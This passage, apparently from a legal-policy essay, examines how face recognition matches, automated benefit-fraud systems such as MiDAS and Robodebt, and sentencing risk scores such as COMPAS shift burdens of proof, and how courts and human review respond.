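In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court gave defendants the right to details of the face recognition search used to identify them. A man had robbed a shop in West New York at gunpoint, and New York City police ran stills from a video through face recognition software, which returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photographs. His lawyers asked for the software's name, error rates and settings, the image police searched with and any edits to it, the gallery of photographs it was compared against, the other candidates,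 and the analyst's qualifications. The court ordered prosecutors to provide such details, relying on the earlier decision that gave Corey Pickett access to TrueAllele's code.

The candidate list is probably the most useful item. A defence lawyer can read it without an expert, and it may show that the software ranked other people above her client or that one of them lived near the crime. Knowing which image the software was given matters too, because an analyst who sharpens a blurred face or fills in a hidden part adds features that the camera never recorded. The decision binds only New Jersey's lower courts. Fan (2025) proposes notice and disclosure before trial more generally, and expert witnesses to explain to juries how such identifications fail.

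### When the match outweighs the documents

People should be able to refute a false match on the spot by proving who they are. In September 2023, security guards stopped Jason Killinger as he left the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, because its face recognition system had flagged him as a man the casino had banned. He alleges in his lawsuit that he showed the police officer his driving licence and other documents, but the officer arrested him anyway. Fingerprints taken at the jail showed that he was not the banned man.

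Killinger's suit also alleges that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests because they weren't properly trained on face matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A US city isn't automatically liable for an officer's mistake, and a plaintiff who blames poor training must show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, October 2026) identifies this as the issue that will decide the city's liability. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the ACLU took up Killinger's cause in September 2026.

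Federal immigration officers may be treating matches the same way as a matter of policy. They use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government databases for their faces. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner. His account of what officials told the committee should carry less weight than a published policy would.

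If the account is right, the practice it describes reverses the order of proof. In immigration court the government must show that a person is not a citizen before she has to show any right to be in the country. An officer who treats the app as definitive decides that question on the street, against someone with better evidence than he has. A birth certificate can be forged or borrowed, so a match that conflicts with one is a fair reason to check further, as long as the check can come out in her favour.

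## Who must prove the debt when a program finds benefit fraud?

A benefits agency can accuse people without meeting them. It sends a letter, waits for a deadline to pass, and takes the money from their next benefit payment, wages or tax refund. During the 2010s, agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands did this on a very large scale, and many of the people they pursued had committed no fraud.

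In administrative law, applicants usually have to show that they qualify for a benefit, while an agency that wants money back has to show that it overpaid. To prove fraud, it must also show that the claimant meant to deceive. But in practice, claimants have to prove that they owe nothing if the agency treats an unanswered letter as an admission or collects the money before hearing from them.

### What an agency must do before it takes the money

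In the United States, the constitutional right to due process limits this. Eldridge, a disabled worker, had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 officials decided that he had recovered and stopped his payments, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him and told courts to weigh three factors:

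- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much additional safeguards would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Roughly, an extra safeguard is worth requiring if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a manual check costs $100 and stops a wrongful $3,000 demand in one case out of ten. Preventing each wrongful demand costs $1,000, so the check looks worthwhile. The justices did not reduce the test to arithmetic, however, and said financial cost alone could not decide the question.

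In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on while they waited. The majority thought Eldridge probably needed his money less, since disability benefits did not depend on poverty. Justice Brennan called this speculative in his dissent. A lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's home, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The majority also expected hearings to add little accuracy, because most disability decisions relied on doctors' written reports.

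The two sides disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 per cent, and the government cited 3.3 per cent. The first figure covered only people who kept appealing after losing a first review. The second gave those reversals as a share of all benefit denials, including those nobody had appealed. Neither figure shows how many of the people who gave up were entitled to benefits.

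Eldridge lost partly because the agency had already told him its tentative conclusion and reasons, invited him to respond, and let his representative read the whole file. An agency that skips these steps can rely much less on the ruling.

If disability benefits continue until a hearing, each month of delay may cost the government a payment it does not owe. An agency reclaiming an old overpayment usually loses little by hearing the claimant first, so the argument for a prior hearing seems stronger in debt cases than in Eldridge's. However, due process did not move the burden of proof in his case, because the statute required him to keep showing that he was disabled.

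### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit records from the previous six years with the wages employers reported. MiDAS could take a case from the first discrepancy to the seizure of wages without staff involvement.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on what a person earned each week. A dissenting judge explained the problem in the 2023 appeal *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (reproduced on FindLaw). In the judge's example, Mary Doe receives benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would divide that by 13 weeks and treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she had no work.

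The system then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether she had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The second was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. MiDAS automatically found fraud if she chose "I needed the money", but only demanded repayment if she chose "I did not understand how to report my earnings". Only the last option, "Other", took the case out of the automated process. If she did not reply in time, usually within ten days, the system found fraud. The US Department of Labor concluded that most of the automated fraud findings were against people who had not replied.

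According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to make clear that the form concerned fraud and to have an examiner review the system's recommendations, but the agency did not follow this advice. But CSG had also told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

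A claimant found to have committed fraud could have to repay the disputed benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest at 1 per cent a month. Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer said that she had quit voluntarily, which would have disqualified her. A member of staff opened a case, and MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an online account that she had little reason to check because she was no longer claiming benefits. She did not reply. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while considering bankruptcy.

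Claimants had 30 days to appeal. The finding arrived in three letters that did not refer to each other, and the state's auditors found that over 90 per cent of calls to the phone number on the letters went unanswered. If a claimant did not appeal, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could garnish wages.

#### How often the findings were wrong

The 93 per cent error rate that critics often cite for the automated findings comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported, although some later accounts credit the state's auditors. The agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, reported a larger review of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).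 Officials reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to defraud anyone. The 85 per cent therefore measures how often the accusation of fraud failed, and the share of people who owed nothing was smaller.

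At an earlier stage of the review, the agency had to support its accusations. The Department of Labor had by then forbidden it to use averaged wages as proof that somebody had worked in a particular week. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reviewers reversed fraud findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals at that stage, or about a third of all the cases reviewed. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud, but the agency could not prove it once it rightly bore the burden of proof again.

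#### What the courts decided

Cahoo and others sued, and in 2019 the Sixth Circuit appeals court let their due-process claim proceed because they alleged that the agency had ended their benefits and seized their money without a prior hearing. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that the agency had not cut off benefits any of them were receiving. It had seized money or refused new benefits only months or years after sending its notices.

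The majority concluded that earlier cases had not clearly established a right to more than this, and gave two supervisors qualified immunity. It still criticised MiDAS, saying that it made no sense to let a program make findings about a person's intent. The dissenting judge thought that the loss occurred when the agency found the claimants guilty and fixed the debt, so the questionnaire was the only step before the loss. That seems the better view, because once the agency had found fraud, the debt would become final unless the claimant acted, whether or not anyone had yet taken any of her wages.

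Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund in June 2015, while his protest, filed on time, was unresolved. It later accepted that he had been eligible and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could sue the state for damages over violations of the state constitution's due-process clause. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

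### Australia: a year's income in 26 equal parts

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, began in 2015 and also relied on averaging. The welfare department compared the tax office's figure for each person's annual income with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the person did not explain a difference, the department could divide the annual figure evenly across the year.

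Suppose Anna earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that amount every fortnight she claimed. Under a simplified rule that pays A$550 a fortnight and deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 a fortnight. Her apparent debt over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

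Suppose that Ben is out of work until December, then earns A$26,000 from January to June while claiming benefits and reporting no earnings. His annual income and declarations are identical to Anna's. The discrepancy is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it cannot help an official tell them apart. Averaging also understates Ben's debt. He should have received no benefits, so he owes A$7,150, but the calculation gives A$5,850. The department needed payslips or employers' records to get either case right.

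The letters left recipients to find those records. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, and it used private debt collectors. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering. It also says the tribunal that heard first appeals repeatedly rejected averaging. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging on everyone else.

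In November 2019 the Australian government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had lost a tax refund to a debt based on averaging. The consent orders declared the demand invalid because the information the department held could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. The department needed evidence of a debt before asking her to disprove it. Because both sides agreed to the orders, the court did not rule on the scheme as a whole in a contested case. That month the government also stopped raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

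Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led a public inquiry into Robodebt, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with social security law. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, she also criticised the department for placing the onus on recipients to establish earnings from up to five years earlier, when nobody had given them a reason to keep records. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes her description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

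Victims had settled a class action in 2021, before the inquiry uncovered much of the evidence, and their lawyers later reopened the case. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The case's funder appealed over its payout in August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September, parliament passed a bill to stop the compensation from reducing victims' benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

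### The Netherlands: a score that chose whom to check

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the account after the year ends. Parents have to show what they spent, which is reasonable in itself because they have the contracts and receipts. But in the 2010s the authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and until 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

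Staff asked the selected parents for documents, often without making clear what was missing. Parents could lose the whole year's benefit over a small gap in their proof. For example, a parent who had received €12,000 but could not show that she had paid the last €300 of her own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they could also refuse her an ordinary payment plan. Appeals seldom helped, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

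A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

In this case the software affected who had to prove their costs, but it did not calculate the debt. If two parents had the same gap in their paperwork, only the one with the higher score might lose a year's benefit. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the parents selected would still have faced a ruinous penalty for a small gap.

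Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government argued that a flag was only a reason to investigate. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but could not verify how the risk model worked because the government had not disclosed the model or its indicators. People also had no general right to be told that the system had flagged them. The judges noted a risk of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, but did not find that it had discriminated against anyone.

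The ruling put the duty to explain on the state, even though a flag did not by itself create a debt. This duty matters because people cannot show that a flag was wrong if they do not know about it.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to choose which claims to check, and says staff make the final decisions. Its housing-benefit system performed much worse than its pilot had suggested. Figures released in 2024 showed that about two-thirds of the claims it marked as high-risk over three years were correct, so officials had needlessly investigated more than 200,000 people. The department's own analysis of a model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. These figures cover investigations and don't measure who received a wrongful demand.

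The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the department require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above £16,000. An account can hold that much for innocent reasons, such as when a claimant is looking after her mother's money. Ministers said a match would only prompt an inquiry. The department still has to show that it overpaid, but for Universal Credit it does not have to show that the claimant was at fault, and it can reclaim money it paid by its own mistake. A criminal fraud prosecution requires proof of dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt. The Act also gives the department new powers to take debts directly from bank accounts, which makes the timing of any challenge more important.

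France's family benefits fund, CNAF, scores the households of about 32 million people for their risk of being overpaid. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of earlier versions in 2023 and found that low income, unemployment and living in a poor area raised the score. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system, arguing that it discriminated. CNAF says the score only selects files for staff to check. French constitutional law bars agencies from basing an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules, but this does little to constrain a score used to select people for checks.

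US unemployment agencies face a clearer rule. In 2015, a federal official told Michigan's agency that before finding fraud it must complete an investigation and give the claimant a chance to rebut the allegation, and that the finding "may not be made by an automated system", according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2021). Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. Its agency must now gather evidence before finding fraud, while a British or French claimant may have to explain herself because of a score she has never seen.

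### The agencies' case

Agencies lose a lot of money to fraud and error. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, including £6.5 billion through fraud. A Michigan audit covered by Bridge Michigan estimated that the state paid $10.2 billion to ineligible or potentially ineligible people during the pandemic. That total doesn't measure fraud, partly because the agency had changed its eligibility requirements several times. Still, checking every claim by hand would increase staff costs and make honest applicants wait longer. The justices in *Mathews* warned that the cost of protecting undeserving claimants may fall on deserving ones.

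These are good reasons to use software to choose which claims to check, but much weaker reasons to skip the check. As the earlier calculation with 100,000 claimants showed, a program can make investigations far more efficient even when most of the people it flags are honest.

A claimant also usually knows more than the agency about where she worked and when, so it often makes sense to ask her for evidence. But her advantage shrinks with time. Michigan's reviewers complained that employers often failed to supply weekly wage records, and a former employee asking for the same records years later is unlikely to do better. A fair rule would let the agency ask her first, then require it to seek the records itself before counting her silence against her.

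Agencies also point out that anyone who disagrees can appeal. Michigan offered several levels of appeal, and administrative judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions in one year. But appeals resolved only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the MiDAS period. The agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them.

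## Can a secret score count against someone?

Michigan's agency could reverse those fraud findings because they concerned the past, and a payslip can show what somebody earned in a particular week. Someone whom a program rates as likely to reoffend, or unlikely to repay a loan, cannot produce a document that shows what she will do next year.

### Predicting and accusing

A risk score applies the record of a group to one of its members. Suppose developers find that police rearrested 60 of every 100 released prisoners with a certain mix of age, past arrests and employment. Their program then gives a high score to the next person with that mix. The figure may be right for the group, but at sentencing nobody can tell whether he will be among the 60 who are rearrested.

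Later events don't settle whether the forecast was right either. If the defendant stays out of trouble, the forecast can still be right, because it allowed for 40 such people. If a judge imprisons him because of the score, he loses the chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Only a validation study of many people can test the score. He can correct the facts that went into it, and he can check the calculation if somebody shows him the formula. But the main claim against him is that people like him usually reoffend, and only the state or the vendor is likely to have the records to test that.

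### What the judge knew about Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge's pre-sentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, which uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its ten-point scales, which rate the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

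Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his history, such as his 12 arrests. He could not see how the program turned the answers into scores, because Northpointe called that a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him without dissent. It reasoned that he could check the answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. That is a partial reply at best, since correct answers don't show that the formula weighs them sensibly. The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently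 support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits, along with five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
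- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The sentencing judge had not seen these warnings. The court upheld the sentence anyway, because it found that he had given the scores "little or no weight". He had said after the sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS.

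The burden of proof made the secrecy worse for Loomis. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court held that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. He would probably have lost anyway, since the court thought that using sex made the scores more accurate. But a defendant with a stronger objection would still have to prove what a formula does without seeing it.

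### Do the warnings work?

The Loomis case suggests that warnings about the scores may not work. Loomis's report already warned against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still urged the judge to consider them in choosing the sentence, and the judge listed them among his reasons for ruling out probation. Although the warning had apparently failed, the Wisconsin Supreme Court responded by requiring more warnings.

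The warnings also don't help a judge decide how far to discount a score. If a Black defendant scores eight out of ten, a judge who knows that some studies have raised questions about race cannot tell whether to treat the eight as a seven or a four. One judge might ignore the score while another ignores the warning. Wisconsin could measure the warnings' effect by comparing the sentences judges choose with and without them.

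In *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron criticised the court for accepting written warnings about a score whose accuracy nobody could challenge. Two justices who agreed with the result also had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. That rule is hard to enforce, because the main evidence of whether a judge relied on the score is the judge's own account. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Trial judges in busy counties are unlikely to do this well, given that, as she admitted, her own court had not understood COMPAS, had got few answers from the lawyers, and had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

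A judge may also count the same evidence twice. The sentencing judge said the scores "reinforced" what he had already concluded from Loomis's history. But according to Northpointe's guide, COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a defendant will reoffend, and the defendant's record has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 75 per cent. If the judge then treats a high score as separate evidence with a ratio of 3, the probability rises to 90 per cent, even though the score may add almost nothing to what the record already showed.

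The best argument for the scores is that judges make predictions with or without them. Without a score, judges use intuition, which nobody can validate, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin was rightly worried about that. A tested formula could be fairer than intuition even if it is secret, though how much fairer depends on the tests.

### How good are the predictions?

The studies cited in *Loomis* had conflicting results. A 2007 review for California's prison system found little evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending. In a 2010 study for the same system, the predictive accuracy of the general COMPAS score was rated 0.70, the conventional minimum, but the violence score fell short. Researchers usually read this figure as the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A rating of 0.5 is therefore no better than tossing a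 coin, and a tool rated 0.70 gets about three in ten such pairs the wrong way round.

Abrahamson also cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If four facts that a court already has work as well as a secret formula, courts seem to gain little by accepting the formula.

These studies are now ten or more years old, and the court itself said that tools need constant checking as populations change, so the studies can't justify relying on a score in 2026. US federal prisons do better with a tool called PATTERN, which helps decide who can earn earlier release. Its scoring sheet is public, and the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to validate the tool every year and publish the results. Those reviews have found that it overestimates reoffending for some racial groups, a serious fault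 that prisoners and their lawyers can at least cite.

The fairness dispute over COMPAS is partly about which error to count. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis, replying in part that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both can be right. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of its reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, and *v* the share of its high-risk people who do reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk is then:

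false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*

Suppose *c* and *v* are both 60 per cent in two groups of 100 people. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the tool rates 30 of them high-risk, along with 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. If 20 people in the second group reoffend, it rates 12 of them high-risk, along with 8 of the 80 who don't, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people rated high-risk reoffend, but a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group. The gap may also reflect policing, since these studies generally count arrests, and police arrest some groups more readily than others.

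### Three courts that asked for more

John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat. A questionnaire-based tool called the LSI-R rated him high-risk, so the judge put him under a stricter form of probation. His lawyer asked for the assessment but got only the cover page, which listed totals under general headings. In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and ordered access to the questions, the answers and the number of points for each. State law allowed the stricter probation only if the score was high enough, so the judge could not have called the score one factor among many.

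The Walls ruling is more limited than it looks. It is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, and it did not cover proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. Loomis already had the questions and his answers, but not the points for each answer. With those points, a defendant can often see which facts raised his score and whether the total is right.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that prison authorities were assessing him with psychological and statistical tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. According to the Yellowhead Institute, an Indigenous-led research centre, almost two decades passed between his complaint and the ruling. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about offenders is accurate, and the court held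 that the service had not done so. The court's summary, *Case in Brief* (2018), says prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

Ewert did not have to prove that the tools overestimated his risk. It seems right to put that burden on the prison service, because it can run a validation study and a single prisoner cannot. Nobody had tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's own population either, but the state's court only required a warning about that.

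A public employer's secret scores met more resistance than Wisconsin's did. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with software that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss them for low scores. Education Week (2017) reported that the vendor's algorithm was proprietary, so neither the teachers nor the district could verify the results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they lacked the information to challenge a dismissal. He thought the district should drop the policy, which would let the vendor keep its algorithm secret. The district settled that October and agreed to restrict its use of the scores, so the claim never went to trial.

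His remedy answers the usual defence of trade secrets, because the company can keep its formula secret but the state can no longer use it against people. Oddly, Houston's teachers had better protection for their jobs than Loomis had for his liberty. The two courts differed mainly over how much the score mattered. A teacher could lose her job over a low score, whereas the Wisconsin court believed that Loomis's scores had not changed his sentence.

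### When the score is the decision

Under European law, it also matters how much a decision relies on a score, but the person who used the score doesn't get to settle that question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

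A company can try to avoid Article 22 by saying that its score is only advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, did this after it supplied negative information about a woman and she was refused a loan. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself a decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

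Otherwise, the judges noted, the woman could not have gotten an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked.

The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out. That makes it easier to test than the reasoning in *Loomis*, which relied on one judge's account of his own thinking, because anyone with the records can count how often a low score leads to a refusal. But the banks hold those records, so a claimant may still struggle to prove that a score was decisive when banks rely on it less heavily.

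### What explanation is owed

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, cited trade secrecy and told her little except that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. For example, a firm could say that she would have passed at a different address, or with one fewer unpaid bill.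 This would help her contest the decision, because she could correct a bill that was never hers or complain that her address had made the difference.

A firm cannot refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The EU approach is a better compromise than Wisconsin's, where nobody outside the company had to see the formula. Its weakness is that a simple explanation can be false, as the Austrian case suggests. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value for each factor, and a year of other scores for comparison. The CJEU did not require that much disclosure in every case, so the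 authority or court will often have to check the explanation itself.

Article 22 may change. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed to replace the article's current prohibition, which has limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. The campaign group Liberties objects that the package would also make it harder for people to get their own data, which they often need before they can contest a score. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft among member states left out the weakening of Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the existing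 Article 22 applies until they produce a new law.

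## Does human review protect the accused?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency can avoid the restriction by giving a person a real part in each decision. Many other rules also rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state laws. Lawmakers have good reason to like it, because a person can notice a circumstance that no programmer foresaw, listen to the accused, and answer for the decision afterwards. Agencies can also add a reviewer without changing the program.

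### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer protects an innocent person only by rejecting the flag against her, which takes time and authority. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor, pointed out in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules. The Detroit officer who saw that she had arrested the wrong woman believed she could not simply disregard the warrant.

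Even a reviewer with enough time and full authority needs information that the program did not use. A Robodebt official who saw only a claimant's annual income and her declarations could not have told whether she was honest. The reviewer should also know how often the program is wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, an official who knows that only 27 per cent of flags are right will probably doubt a flag more than one who knows only the false positive rate.

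### What review adds

In that example, the program flagged 1,800 fraudsters and 4,900 honest people. Suppose reviewers reject 60 per cent of the false flags and 10 per cent of the true ones. That leaves 1,620 true flags and 1,960 false ones, so 45 per cent of the remaining flags are right. Review spares 2,940 honest people, which is a large benefit, but a person whose flag remains is still more likely to be honest than not.

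These reviewers keep 90 per cent of true flags and 40 per cent of false ones, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. If they still reject 10 per cent of true flags, they must reject about 67 per cent of false ones for a surviving flag to be more likely right than wrong. For 95 per cent of surviving flags to be right, they must reject more than 98 per cent of false ones.

The number of flags that staff reject is poor evidence that they are checking well. If they rejected 30 per cent of all flags at random, they would on average keep 70 per cent of the correct flags and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, so the remaining flags would be right no more often than before. To show that its reviewers help, an agency has to find out which of their decisions were correct.

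The next table applies the same rejection rates to the three base rates used earlier. The last column assumes that two reviewers must both approve a flag and that their mistakes are independent.

| Base rate of fraud | Flags that are right before review | After one reviewer | After two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| 2% | 27% | 45% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% | 91% | 96% |

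The last column is optimistic, because a false flag that fooled the first reviewer probably looks more convincing than most and is likely to fool the second more than 40 per cent of the time.

The rejection rates are invented, and few agencies publish real ones. Michigan offers a rough comparison. Its system made some fraud findings alone and referred others to an investigator, and officials later reversed the referred findings about half as often as the rest. The investigators seem to have helped, though their cases may have been different to begin with.

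### Why reviewers agree with the software

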